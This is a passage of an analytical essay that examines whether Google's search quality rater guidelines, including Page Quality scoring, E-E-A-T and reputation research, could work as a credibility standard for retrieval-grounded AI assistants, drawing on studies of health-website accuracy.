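# Search quality rating standards as a definition of credible evidence for AI assistants

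## What search quality raters do and where an AI assistant could use their standard

Search quality raters are paid to score web pages and search results against a search engine's written instructions. Google works with thousands of them and publishes the manual they follow, the search quality rater guidelines (here "rater guidelines"). The current edition, dated 11 September 2025, is 182 pages long. It covers how to tell a good page from a bad one, how to check whether the people behind a website are trustworthy, and which topics need extra care because a bad page could hurt someone.

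An AI assistant that searches the web also needs a rule for which pages count as good evidence, because it writes its answer after reading only a few of the pages it finds. The rater guidelines are among the most detailed candidates for such a rule, but Google wrote them for a different purpose.

### How Google tests a change to its search engine

Google acknowledges in its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview of the rating programme, that its ranking systems often cannot tell from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect. The systems rely instead on signals, which are measurable clues that tend to go with quality, such as the number of good pages that link to a page. When engineers add a signal or change the weight of an old one, they need a check from outside the software on whether the results improved, and raters provide it.

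The test starts with a sample of searches, perhaps a few hundred, of the kind the engineer wants to improve. It uses a sample because many millions of the queries that arrive each day are new to the search engine (Google, 2008). In a side-by-side experiment, a rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one with the proposed change and one without, and reports which set is better and why. Raters also score individual pages on two scales. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, and Needs Met measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query. The Needs Met score depends heavily on the query. Google's manual for raters, *General Guidelines* (2025), gives the example of an encyclopedia article on cash machines, which is very helpful to someone researching their history but doesn't meet the needs of someone in Livingston, Wyoming, who typed "atm near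 me".

Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, explained in federal court in October 2023 how the company combines raters' scores. According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), he testified that Google combines the ratings of single results into a score for each query, then combines the query scores across the sample into one number from 0 to 100, called information satisfaction. He estimated that losing Wikipedia would lower this number by about half a point. Most ranking changes presumably have a far smaller effect, which would show up only when many ratings go into the total.

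Raters' judgments are one input to Google's decision to launch a change. Google also switches the change on for a small share of real users, usually starting at 0.1%, and compares them with a control group on what they click, how long they take to click and how often they abandon a search. Engineers and data scientists review all the results before a launch. For 2023, Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches, or about 26 side-by-side experiments for every launch. In an earlier year the ratio was about 11, based on the 18,015 experiments and 1,653 launches reported in Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*.

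Google uses the ratings to measure how well its whole search system works. They also give Google examples of helpful and unhelpful results, which it uses to improve the system. No single rating moves a page up or down in the results. Google says this is because people could never rate every page on the web.

### The people who do the rating

Google reported about 16,000 raters in its November 2023 overview: roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they speak more than 80 languages. In an earlier post, Google had reported more than 10,000 raters. There seems to be no newer count than the 2023 figure, which Rijo still used in October 2026. Google warned that the numbers vary with its operational needs.

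Outside vendors employ the raters, who must pass a test on the guidelines. The raters represent the people of their locale, meaning the language and place for which they rate. They are supposed to set aside their opinions, religious beliefs and political views and follow the cultural standards of that locale. They must also turn off their ad blockers so that they see each page as an ordinary visitor would.

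Google's requirements for rating page quality are experience as an ordinary web user, a thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. Raters do not need expertise in the subject of the page. A rater who doesn't know enough about the subject can return a task and give "lack expertise" as the reason. One of Google's examples of a query that might justify this is about the pattern in which the body secretes cortisol. The standard therefore has to work for people who often cannot check a technical claim themselves. Much of the evidence they can use is about who published the page, who wrote it, and what other people think of them.

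### From leaked document to public manual

For years the public saw the manual only through leaks. In June 2005 a Dutch-run site called SearchBistro drew wide attention to Google's rating operation, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Human Touch* (2005) recorded. The same site posted a 22-page manual that Google had last revised on 31 December 2003, according to SEO Book's *Google Search Result Quality Evaluators*. Further copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and the 2011 copy had 125 pages. In 2013 Google released its own version, cut to 43 pages from the 161 that raters were using. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* compared the two texts and found that Google had removed the entire part on page quality, which matters most to anyone looking for a standard of evidence. Google published the full 160-page manual in November 2015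 and described its contents as "what Google thinks search users want" (Google, 2015).

In December 2022 Google added Experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of a subject, to the guidelines' criteria of Expertise, Authoritativeness and Trust (Google, 2022). The four are abbreviated E-E-A-T, and Trust is the deciding quality. The January 2025 edition grew from 170 to 181 pages, mostly to deal with spam, and defined generative AI for the first time. The September 2025 edition revised the definitions of "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, on which bad content could harm health, finances, safety or society. It also added examples for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. A Google spokesperson called the September edition a minor update that left the rating guidance unchanged (Search Engine Land, *Google updates search quality raters guidelines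 adding AI Overview examples*, 2025).

The September 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of December 2026. Rijo treated it as current in October, and Schwartz (2026) mentions no newer one in *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report*, his summary of the month's most significant search news. Google still draws on the text, and in the autumn of 2026 it added the raters' criteria for a page's main content (effort, originality, skill and accuracy) to its public advice for website owners. Schwartz (2026) details the change in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA*.

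### How a grounded assistant arrives at its sources

A grounded assistant is an AI system that retrieves documents and bases its answer on them, usually with citations. Suppose someone asks one whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Designs differ, but the work typically goes through these steps:

1. *Question.* The language model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "ibuprofen blood pressure medication interaction".
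2. *Retrieval.* A search component, the retriever, compares the query with an index of pages and returns a ranked list. Some retrievers count shared words. Others convert the query and each passage into long lists of numbers and look for passages whose numbers lie close to the query's, which tends to pick out passages with a similar meaning.
3. *Choice of sources.* The model, or a separate ranking program, selects a handful of results. Their text goes into the model's input next to the question.
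4. *Answer.* The model writes a reply from that text and whatever it absorbed in training.
5. *Citations.* The system attaches links to particular sentences, so that the reader can check them.

The list from step 2 might contain a page from a national health service, the manufacturer's leaflet, a forum thread and a blog run by a company that sells herbal remedies for high blood pressure. All four match the query, but matching only tests whether a page is on topic. The blog may well match best because its owner wrote it to attract this search.

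The assistant's answer can fail in two ways. It may accurately report what the herbal company's blog says when the blog is not credible enough for the topic of the question, which is a failure of *source suitability*. Or it may cite the health service for something the health service never wrote, which is a failure of *citation fidelity*. The rater guidelines are a standard for pages, so they apply most directly to source suitability.

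### Four places for a source standard

**The retriever.** A developer could give every page in the index a quality score and let it count in the ranking. In the simplest version, a page *d* gets, for a query *q*, the total

score(*q*, *d*) = relevance(*q*, *d*) + λ × quality(*d*)

where λ is a number that sets how much quality weighs against relevance. Say the herbal blog has a relevance of 0.80 and a quality of 0.2, and the health service page has 0.74 and 0.9. With λ at zero the blog comes first. The health service overtakes it as soon as λ passes 0.06 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.09. A developer might set λ high for medical questions and close to zero for someone who wants pictures of kittens.

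A developer can use the rating guidelines to produce training labels. People, or another model, apply the guidelines to pairs of answers and mark which answer in each pair rests on better sources. The developer uses many of these judgements to train a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements and can then score new outputs without a human. Further training pushes the assistant towards outputs that score well. The standard then shapes the assistant's behaviour, but nobody can read it by inspecting the model.

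Developers can also include the standard in the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This requires no training, and the instructions are easy to change. But the manual's 182 pages are a lot to process for each question, and much of it covers things like how to report duplicate results on Google's rating platform. A developer would probably write a summary and have to decide which definitions and examples to leave out.

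A developer can also use the standard to grade an assistant without steering it. The developer asks two versions of the assistant the same few hundred questions, collects the pages each version cites, has raters or a model score those pages, and compares the average scores.

Of the four, evaluation is closest to what Google does with its raters, and it tolerates errors in single ratings best. If those errors are independent, the random error in an average over 400 queries is only a twentieth of the error in one rating. Averaging does not remove a bias that all raters share, however. An assistant that picks three pages for a question about ibuprofen gets very little help from averaging, and the person asking sees only that one answer.

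### The argument for borrowing the manual

The appeal of the rater guidelines is easy to see. They already exist, anyone can read them, and thousands of people have worked from them for years, in dozens of languages. A company that starts from a blank page would have to write its own account of trustworthy medical pages, fake reviews and anonymous news sites, and Google has done much of that work. Still, a manual can be useful for testing a search engine and unsuitable as a rule of evidence. The case for using it in the second role needs seven premises:

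1. **Its terms can be applied to real pages.** Words such as "trust", "reputation" and "expertise" must pick out something that a rater or a model can find on a page or by looking into its publisher, including in awkward cases.
2. **Those who apply it agree.** Two careful people, or a person and a model, must give the same page roughly the same score. Otherwise the score reflects who did the rating.
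3. **Higher scores go with greater accuracy.** Pages that rate well must be right more often than pages that rate badly, at least on questions of fact.
4. **A page's score carries over to the claim it is cited for.** Raters score whole pages. An assistant cites a page in support of one sentence, and a good page can contain a weak sentence or lie outside its publisher's field.
5. **A model can be made to choose by it.** Training or instruction must change which sources the assistant actually uses, beyond changing how it talks about them.
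6. **The scores stay informative once publishers aim at them.** The manual is public and a citation from an assistant is worth money, so website owners have a reason to imitate whatever earns a high score.
7. **People who disagree about the facts can accept its authority.** An assistant with users on every side of a dispute needs a rule that the losing side could still regard as fair.

If all seven premises hold, a developer has good reason to adopt the rater guidelines as the specification for choosing sources. A developer who only wants to grade finished answers doesn't need premise 5, and premise 6 matters less if the scores stay inside a private test, where publishers gain nothing from them.

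## Page quality: how a rater scores a page

A Page Quality task gives the rater a web address, a grid for notes, a slider for the score and a box for comments. Google splits the work into three steps:

1. Work out the true purpose of the page. If the purpose is harmful, or the page disguises it, the score is Lowest.
2. Check whether the page could harm people, whether it is untrustworthy and whether it is spam. Any of these also means Lowest.
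3. If the page passes, judge how well it achieves its purpose.

Raters give this score without considering the query that led to the page. Premise 1 of the case for borrowing the manual depends on whether people can carry out the three steps on real pages, and whether the score gives an assistant any information about evidence.

### Finding the purpose

The purpose of a page is the reason someone created it. A currency converter exists to calculate amounts, and a newspaper's homepage exists to inform people about recent events. Most purposes are this obvious. One of Google's harder examples is a seemingly pointless page of photographs with mouths drawn on them. It belongs to a humour site that invites visitors to post such pictures, so its purpose is humour or artistic expression, which counts as helping people.

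A page's purpose determines what the rater looks for next. Medical advice has to agree with expert consensus, a how-to video needs skill, and a song needs talent and originality. Raters don't rank one purpose above another as long as the page exists to help people, so an encyclopedia article doesn't rate higher than a joke because of its purpose.

A page's stated purpose is sometimes not its real one. The manual includes an article about moving a baby from breast milk to whole milk, on a blog that promises parents the information they need to make informed decisions. The blog's terms of use describe the articles as a proof of concept for AI enthusiasts, not intended for the general public, and warn that an AI model may have partly written some of them. Google rates the article Lowest, and its explanation doesn't point to any specific error about milk. An assistant that receives only the article's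 text can't find the evidence against it, because that evidence is on a different page of the site.

### Screening for harm and deception

Google sorts the pages that fail the screening into three overlapping groups. Harmful pages encourage violence, self-harm or hatred, or mislead people in ways that could hurt them. Untrustworthy pages deceive visitors or omit essential information, such as who runs a shop that takes card payments. Spammy pages contain gibberish, text planted by hackers or large amounts of copied material.

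The screening comes before any credit for quality. An author's expertise or life experience cannot make up for a page being harmful, and raters must check government, university and charity websites the same way as any other. For example, a page on the U.S. Green Building Council website repeats the words "Buy Xanax" with a link. Spammers put it there because the rest of the website is good, but the page still gets the Lowest rating. An assistant that worked from a list of approved websites would have accepted the page.

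Google lets raters give a page the Lowest rating if they strongly suspect it is malicious, even without proof. This makes sense because raters have limited time and shouldn't test a dubious download by clicking on it. An assistant could adopt the same rule for questions that many pages answer, because dropping one good page by mistake would matter little. But for an obscure question with two relevant pages, the same mistake could remove half the evidence.

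### Main content and its four tests

The third step depends mostly on the main content, which Google defines as any part of the page that directly helps it achieve its purpose. This includes the title and any text, pictures, calculator or game that serves that purpose. On a shop's product page, it also includes the tabs with customer reviews, shipping terms and safety information. Supplementary content, such as navigation links, makes the page pleasant to use but doesn't directly serve its purpose. Everything else is advertising, which affects the score only if it obstructs or deceives visitors.

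Raters judge the main content by four tests:

- *Effort* is the extent to which a human being actively worked to create satisfying content. A person who translates a poem puts in effort, and so does one who builds a translation service. Someone who runs thousands of existing pages through translation software and checks none of them does not.
- *Originality* is the extent to which the page offers something that other websites lack. If others have similar content, the rater considers whether this page is the original source.
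- *Talent or skill* has to be sufficient to give visitors a satisfying experience.
- *Accuracy* matters for informational pages. On high-stakes topics it includes agreement with well-established expert consensus.

Raters should spend a few minutes with the main content and try it out, for instance by putting a product in the shopping cart or playing a game.

Only the last test is directly about truth. Originality has some indirect value as evidence, because ten websites that rewrite the same press release amount to one source. An assistant that cites three of them has not verified the claim, and preferring the original would help it avoid this mistake.

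Effort is a weaker clue. Google gives a Low rating to the main content of a page titled "How many centimeters are in a meter?" that surrounds a little helpful information with off-topic text. Another Low page makes visitors scroll past photographs and reviews of unrelated foods to reach a recipe for Butterbeer. Both pages waste a person's time, but a language model can easily extract the number or the recipe. Page Quality partly measures how comfortable a page is for human visitors, and a developer who wants a standard of evidence could drop most of that part.

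### Five levels and the steps between them

The scale has five named levels. Raters can also choose Lowest+, Low+, Medium+ or High+, each halfway to the next level, which makes nine possible scores.

| Level | What it means | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Harmful, deceptive, untrustworthy or spam, or so poor that the page fails to achieve its purpose | A medical page about dry socket, a dental condition, with no information about who is responsible for it |
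| Low | Lacks something important or has a milder fault | An article on how long flu lasts, with no evidence that the author has medical expertise |
| Medium | Achieves its purpose but isn't special, or mixes strengths with a fault | A short Wikipedia article about baroque pearls |
| High | Achieves its purpose well | A detailed encyclopedia article about the American Civil War |
| Highest | Achieves its purpose very well | A flu page on a leading medical website |

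One fault is enough for a Low rating, while a High rating requires at least one strength, which can be the main content, the reputation of the website or author, or a high level of E-E-A-T. A Highest rating requires at least one of these strengths to a greater degree. A rater deciding between two scores chooses the lower one, and a rater deciding among three chooses the middle one.

The boundary between Low and Medium is blurred. A single fault justifies Low, but Medium also covers pages with one fault and some redeeming qualities. Google rates two pages on which advertising or other clutter seriously distracts from the main content. A forum discussion about washing ballet shoes gets Medium because the dancers who post there know the subject from experience. A recipe for gluten-free cheesecake, surrounded by shocking and racy pictures, gets Low. Both ratings seem reasonable, but a rater couldn't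 tell from the written rule alone how much experience makes up for how much clutter.

Raters may also rate a page High or Low for a reason the guidelines don't mention, as long as they explain it in the comment box. This is sensible for human raters, but it means the rules don't fully determine the score, so anyone who turns the guidelines into a specification should keep the examples along with the definitions.

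### Needs Met and the query

Needs Met brings the query back in. The rater works out what the person who typed it probably wanted and chooses one of five levels:

- *Fully Meets* applies only when nearly everyone who types the query wants the same specific result and the rater has found it. Examples are the Amazon website for "amazon" and the right number for "how tall was julia child".
- *Highly Meets* is for very helpful results, and for most queries it is the highest possible score.
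- *Moderately Meets* is for helpful results.
- *Slightly Meets* is for less helpful results, or for results that help only under an unlikely reading of the query.
- *Fails to Meet* is for results that are useless to almost everyone, such as a page about an overheated pet for "hot dog".

Google (2023) simplified these definitions in a November update. In January 2025, it added guidance on less common interpretations of a query (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*, 2025).

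A page can score well on Page Quality and badly on Needs Met. In an example from Google's manual, the query is "how many octaves on a guitar" and the result gives the number of octaves on a piano. The page is a good source on pianos and rates Medium+ to High on Page Quality, but the result is rated Fails to Meet because it is useless to someone asking about guitars.

A low-quality page rarely gets a high Needs Met rating. Raters cannot give Highly Meets to an untrustworthy or inaccurate page, and a scam or a page of gibberish Fails to Meet even if it is on topic. The exception is when a person clearly wants to reach a particular website. Google rates the Flat Earth Society's homepage Lowest for page quality, but the same page would be Fully Meets if someone typed the society's web address, since people are allowed to search for any website they like.

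This exception points to a difficulty for assistants. The Flat Earth Society's homepage is probably the best evidence of what the society believes, but it is terrible evidence about the shape of the earth. Its Page Quality score is the same for both questions. A developer who stores one quality score for each page would need another rule for questions about what a person or group claims.

### Four pages about sleep medicines in pregnancy

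A user might ask an assistant, "Which sleep medicines are safe in pregnancy?" Google uses a similar example to distinguish personal experience from expertise. People who have struggled to sleep while pregnant can offer safe, non-medical tips, such as how to arrange pillows, but information about which sleep medications are safe should come from experts.

The four pages below and their scores are invented, but the scores follow the manual's rules and its closest examples. The first is a national health agency's page on sleep medicines in pregnancy, with a date and a named medical reviewer. The second is a forum thread in which parents describe how they slept in the last three months of pregnancy. Most write about pillows, but one names the tablets she took every night and says her baby is fine. The third is an article called "The safest sleep aids for expectant mothers". It looks like an independent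 review, but it comes from a company that sells the herbal capsule it ranks first. The fourth is a clear and accurate summary of the medical advice on a website that gives no author, owner or contact details.

| Invented page | Page Quality | Needs Met |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency's page | Highest | Highly Meets |
| Parents' forum thread | Low, or Lowest if the advice about tablets is dangerous | Slightly Meets at best |
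| Supplement seller's article | Lowest | Fails to Meet |
| Unsigned, accurate summary | Lowest | Slightly Meets at best |

**The health agency's page** is easy to rate, because Google gives Highest to similar reference pages about flu and meningitis. The page cannot be rated Fully Meets, because no single short answer to the question would satisfy everyone and a short answer could mislead. If the page covered insomnia in general and never mentioned pregnancy, it could still be rated Highest, but it would do little to answer this question.

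**The forum thread** would probably be High without the post about tablets, because Google values first-hand experience on difficult subjects when it is safe and consistent with expert consensus. In that post, someone with no medical training gives medical advice. A page where strangers answer a question about chest pain and smoking is Lowest because some of the answers are dangerous. One post out of thirty could therefore decide the pregnancy thread's score, and the rater would have to find out whether the tablets are safe or return the task for lack of expertise.

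**The supplement seller's article** fails the first step because it poses as a review but exists to sell capsules. Google's closest example is a supplement maker's article on a news website. Google rates it Lowest even though a banner labels it as sponsored content, partly because readers could still mistake it for the newspaper's own work. An honest product page for the same capsule would pass the first step, because selling things is a legitimate purpose. It would still be a poor source on safety, because the seller has an interest in the answer.

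**The unsigned summary** of dry socket is rated Lowest only because nobody can tell who is responsible for it. Google gives that rating to every page on a high-stakes topic that has no information about its owner or author. If the website named its owner but showed no sign of medical expertise, the summary would probably be rated Low, like the flu article in the first table.

So the accurate summary and the misleading sales article get the same Page Quality score. This is defensible because a rater without medical training, like most readers, cannot distinguish the summary from an equally tidy page with one dangerous mistake in it. And an assistant that has also found the health agency's page loses nothing by ignoring the summary. But the rule causes a problem when the unsigned page is the only one that answers the question. The assistant then has to choose between a source it cannot vouch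 for and no source, and the manual has no instructions for that choice because raters never have to write an answer.

### What a high score says about evidence

The sleep-medicine example suggests that raters can apply most of the manual's terms to real pages. When a definition doesn't settle a case, the examples usually include a similar page. The part of premise 1 about applying the terms looks sound for ordinary informational pages.

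Page quality scores make sense as ratings of how well each page does its job, but comparing them across page types doesn't show which page is better evidence for a factual claim. Google gives Highest to "Henri 2, Paw de Deux", a film student's video about his mother's cat, which won a prize for the best cat video on the internet. It also gives Highest to an error page with a cartoon, from a publication known for its cartoons, where a visitor learns only that the address no longer exists. The Wikipedia article about baroque pearls gets Medium.

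Relevance will keep the cat video out of most answers, but it won't keep out satire. Google rates an article on a humour website High because it is funny and original and the website is well known for such articles. Suppose a developer spaces the five levels evenly from 0 for Lowest to 1 for Highest and uses them as the quality scores in the retriever's formula. When someone asks why a football club sacked its coach, a satirical article about the sacking has a relevance of 0.78 and a quality of 0.75, and a plain news report has 0.80 and 0.5. The satire ranks first once λ, the weight on quality, passes 0.02 ÷ 0.25, or 0.08. The health service's page in the ibuprofen example needed a λ of about 0.09 to overtake the herbal company's blog, so any weight large enough to correct that ranking would also put the satire above the news report.

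A developer could fix this fairly easily. Raters already identify a page's purpose in the first step, so the developer could store the purpose alongside the score and compare scores only among pages that exist to inform. This would still leave some odd cases. One page in the manual collects answers to the question of how long most cancer patients live. The answers come from non-experts, many of whom describe how long a loved one lived after diagnosis. Google rates the page Highest because it offers experience and not medical advice. Someone facing the disease may well find it more helpful than a table of survival rates. But it is weak evidence of how long patients live, because the people who chose to post are not a representative sample. An assistant could use the page to describe what families went through, but it would need another source for survival times.

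Page Quality also differs from truth on strictly informational pages. Accuracy is part of the definition, and a mild inaccuracy is evidence of Low quality, but an error lowers the score only if the rater notices it. Google uses four medical pages as examples of Highest, and the justifications listed for all four are the website's reputation and its E-E-A-T. These are reasons to expect a page to be accurate, but they come mostly from facts about the publisher, so a rater could still miss a mistake in the text.

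If visitors need a subscription to see a page's main content, the rater ends the task without scoring the page. This is a small gap for a search engine, but it would leave many journal articles unscored for an assistant that answers scientific questions. A developer would have to decide what a missing score means.

### What Microsoft publishes about Bing

Google is not the only search company with published criteria. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, lists the main factors in Bing's ranking in rough order of importance. Relevance comes first and "Quality and Credibility" second, ahead of user engagement and freshness. Quality and credibility include how clear a website's purpose is, how usable it is, and how much authority a page has. Microsoft judges authority by four factors:

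- *Reputation* depends on what types of other websites link to the site.
- *Level of discourse* is low if the content promotes violence or resorts to name-calling or bullying.
- *Level of distortion* concerns how well the site separates fact from opinion.
- *Origination and transparency of ownership* concerns whether the site reports first-hand information and, if it doesn't, whether it credits its source.

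Much of this overlaps with Google's manual, but two of the differences matter for evidence. First, Google's raters read what people have written about a website and ignore statistics such as its traffic, while Microsoft describes reputation in terms of links. A computer can count links for billions of pages, but links give less information about why anyone trusts the site. Second, Microsoft's test for distortion is closer to what an assistant needs than Google's tests of effort or talent. Under this test, clearly labelled satire has more authority than satire that hides what it is. This makes the label part of the assessment, though an assistant could still cite a labelled joke as fact.

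Microsoft trains its ranking models partly on labels from human judges, AI systems under human oversight, or both. It gives its judges guidance, but its public account covers each factor in a few sentences and includes no scoring scale or collection of scored pages. A developer could add the test for distortion to Google's scale, but would then have to write examples that distinguish opinion from distortion.

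## Trust and reputation: judging who stands behind a page

Raters who cannot check a dosage or a tax rule themselves have to judge the people who published it. Google gives them a list of qualities to look for in a page and its creator, called E-E-A-T. It also asks them to do reputation research, which means finding out whether other people think the creator has those qualities. Both methods would be useful to an assistant only if they lead it to accurate pages. Premise 3 of the case for borrowing the manual is that they do.

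### The four parts of E-E-A-T

Google defines the four parts like this:

- *Experience* is the extent to which the creator has the necessary first-hand or life experience. A reviewer who has used a product has it, and one who hasn't does not.
- *Expertise* is the extent to which the creator has the necessary knowledge or skill. For advice on rewiring a house, an electrician has it and a lover of antique homes may not.
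- *Authoritativeness* is the extent to which people know the creator or website as a go-to source for the topic. The government's passport page is the official source on passport renewal, but most topics have no single source like that.
- *Trust* is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Experience, Expertise and Authoritativeness help the rater assess Trust, but they cannot make up for a lack of it. Google's example is a highly experienced and expert scammer whom everyone considers the go-to person for scams. The scammer's page still has low E-E-A-T. A developer who scored each part from 0 to 1 and took the average would give this page 0.75. To follow the manual, the developer would have to cap the overall score at the Trust score.

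The kind of trust a page needs depends on its purpose. An online shop needs secure payment and reliable customer service, while an informational page on a high-stakes topic must be accurate. For an assistant looking for evidence, accuracy and honesty matter far more than a shop's customer service.

Accuracy is part of the definition of Trust, so a rater who could check every statement on a page would hardly need to consider Experience, Expertise or Authoritativeness. The value of these three as evidence depends on whether experienced, expert and well-regarded publishers are more accurate.

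### When experience is enough

First-hand experience can be enough on a high-stakes topic, as with tips for sleeping in pregnancy, if the page shares what someone went through and leaves expert advice to experts. In Google's other examples, people being treated for liver cancer can describe how they cope, but information about treatment options and life expectancy should come from experts. Someone who has used a retirement savings service can review it, but shouldn't advise strangers on how much to save.

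A question such as "what is chemotherapy like?" calls for both kinds of source, and an assistant would have to track which kind supports each sentence.

A conflict of interest makes even first-hand accounts less trustworthy. Google considers reviews by people who own a product potentially very valuable, but warns raters about reviews by the manufacturer or by influencers the manufacturer pays. Both may know the product better than any customer, but they benefit from praising it.

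An interested party can still be a useful source. Google also gives a local shop's social media page as an example of an authoritative source on what is on sale now. The shop is the best source on its own prices but a poor one on whether its goods are better than a competitor's. A single score can't show this difference, as with the Flat Earth Society's homepage, so a developer would need to record what the publisher has to gain and check whether that bears on the question.

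### How raters research a reputation

Every Page Quality task requires reputation research, because a dishonest page can look fine. One of Google's examples is an attractive online shop for children's jungle gyms. Elsewhere on the web, a news article reports financial fraud by the shop, and many customers say they sent money and received nothing.

The research has four steps:

1. Work out who is responsible for the website and, if it is someone else, who created the content.
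2. Search for that name while excluding the website's own pages. For IBM, a rater might type "ibm -site:ibm.com" or "ibm reviews -site:ibm.com", where the minus sign removes results from IBM's website.
3. Read what independent people have written, for instance in news articles, Wikipedia, magazines, forum discussions or expert recommendations. The company's official social media pages don't count as independent.
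4. Check that this evidence fits the topic. A website can be a go-to source for funny videos and a bad source for financial information. On high-stakes topics, the opinions that matter are those of experts in the field, and a recommendation from a professional society is strong evidence.

Raters need to be particularly careful with customer reviews, because owners can write or buy them. A few complaints are normal for any large shop, but credible reports of fraud are evidence of an extremely negative reputation. To judge a professional author, raters can consider degrees, expert co-authors, citations and employment history, though a dishonest publisher can invent both the author and the degrees.

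Raters often find no information about a website's reputation. Google tells them that this is neither a good nor a bad sign for a small website, since many local businesses and community organisations rely on word of mouth. Raters should then pay extra attention to the rest of the page, especially on high-stakes topics. Finding nothing about a large website would be more surprising.

### From a good hospital to a good web page

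Google gives the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital in Ohio, as an example of a positive reputation. Wikipedia describes it as "one of the top 4 hospitals in the United States", and news articles confirm this. Google concludes, "Users can trust medical information on this website."

This conclusion assumes that a hospital with a good reputation also publishes reliable web pages. But a hospital's reputation is mainly about how well it treats patients, and different people may be responsible for its website. The inference is plausible if the hospital's specialists write or review the pages, and more so because a dangerous mistake would embarrass a famous hospital. But a hospital's website also has to attract patients, so a page about an operation may come from an organisation that sells the operation. Google's own rule is that reputation evidence must fit the topic, so a list of the best hospitals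 is somewhat indirect evidence about a page on, say, vitamins.

Researchers have treated an organization's reputation and the quality of its website as separate questions. *Do the Leading Children's Hospitals have Quality Web Sites?* (Kind, Wheeler and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the websites of 26 prominent American children's hospitals because the hospitals were famous for their care but nobody had described the quality of their websites. Only a third of the websites had content for children and adolescents. That is a gap in service rather than a medical error, but the hospitals' rankings would not have revealed it.

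In a more recent Australian study, *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024) scored 20 websites about statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, against a 40-point checklist. The top scores were 23 for Wikipedia, 21 for Drugs.com and 20 for MedicineNet. The paper's references appear to list the websites in order of search rank. If so, the Mayo Clinic, another famous American hospital, scored 16, which was above the average of 14.35 but well below Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

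None of the 20 websites contradicted the checklist, so the Mayo Clinic's page lost points for what it left out. An assistant could still have trusted its statements. So the Cleveland Clinic inference seems reasonable as a starting expectation about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the page is complete or better than its competitors. A medical reviewer named on the page or a professional society's recommendation of the website to patients would be more direct evidence.

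### Quality marks, checklists and medical accuracy

Long before AI assistants existed, people worried about online health information and produced many lists of signs that a website is credible. Typical items are a named author, a date, references and a statement of who paid for the website. The Health On the Net Foundation turned such a list into a certificate, the HONcode seal. *A Cross‐Sectional Study of the Quality of Online Information on Periodontal Surgery* sets out the seal's eight criteria, which include authors' credentials, sources, funding and a clear separation of advertising from information. These lists overlap enough with E-E-A-T that tests of them are useful evidence on premise 3.

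The early results were mixed. *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet* (Fallis and Frické, 2002) compared 100 pages about treating fever in children with authoritative medical sources. The more accurate pages were more likely to display the HONcode seal, have an organisation's domain name and carry a copyright notice. Having a named author, or one with medical credentials, did not correlate with accuracy, and advertising did not correlate with inaccuracy. A copyright notice is unlikely to make a page more accurate. Perhaps careful organisations tended to add one, but any publisher can do so in a minute.

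*Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* (Kunst, Groot and colleagues, 2002) examined 121 websites on five topics, including sprained ankles and emergency contraception. The researchers checked whether each website gave the source of its information, its date, and some indication of how strong the evidence was. Websites with these features tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was slight or at best moderate. One reason is that 93% of the websites described their source, so this feature could hardly separate accurate websites from inaccurate ones.

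Ling and colleagues found no significant correlation between their accuracy scores and a 13-item credibility checklist. The individual scores give a correlation of about 0.19. With only 20 websites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Websites with the HONcode seal averaged 16 points for accuracy and those without it 13.25, but this difference was not statistically significant either. *User’s Search for Information*, which covers websites about infections caught in healthcare settings, reports a significant correlation of 0.365 between credibility and accuracy in a sample of websites in three languages.

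Some of these studies use "accuracy" to mean largely coverage. Kunst and colleagues measured the proportion of guideline statements that a website included, and the statin checklist also gave most of its points for coverage. A page that correctly answers one narrow question would score badly on both. Digital Health describes a review of 79 studies in which Eysenbach and colleagues objected to this practice because many websites deliberately cover one topic. For an assistant that can combine several pages, false statements matter much more than missing ones.

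*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) is more informative because it counts false statements. The researchers collected 343 pages by typing 15 breast cancer queries into five search engines. They checked each page for 15 quality criteria, and two clinicians independently assessed its accuracy. They found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of the pages (5.2%). No criterion or combination of criteria reliably identified the inaccurate pages, and the number of criteria a page met explained only 1.6% of the variation in whether it had errors.

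Although the sample contained few inaccurate pages, it still revealed one useful sign of inaccuracy. The odds of finding an inaccurate statement were 15.6 times as high on pages that discussed complementary and alternative medicine as on pages that did not. A page's topic was a far better predictor of inaccuracy than whether its author was named. This is evidence against checklists of outward signs, but it is compatible with Google's practice of comparing pages on high-stakes topics with expert consensus.

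The studies mostly tested what websites display about themselves, which is only one kind of evidence Google's raters use. The publisher's identity seems to matter more. In *Evaluating the quality of social media content*, a study of posts about a liver disease, health professionals scored 78% for accuracy, compared with 51% for alternative practitioners, 55% for other people, and 54% for accounts that didn't reveal who they were. *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of research on COVID-19 information, found that inaccurate statements were less common from governments and health care organisations and more common from independent users. News organisations did well in one of the reviewed studies and badly in another.

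So premise 3 has some support, at least in medicine, if a high score reflects who really published the page, but very little if it reflects whether the page has an author box, a date and references.

### Reading across websites

The best-known study of how people find out who is behind a website is *Lateral Reading*, by the education researchers Wineburg and McGrew (2017). They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud while evaluating live websites. Participants could click on anything and search the web as they normally would.

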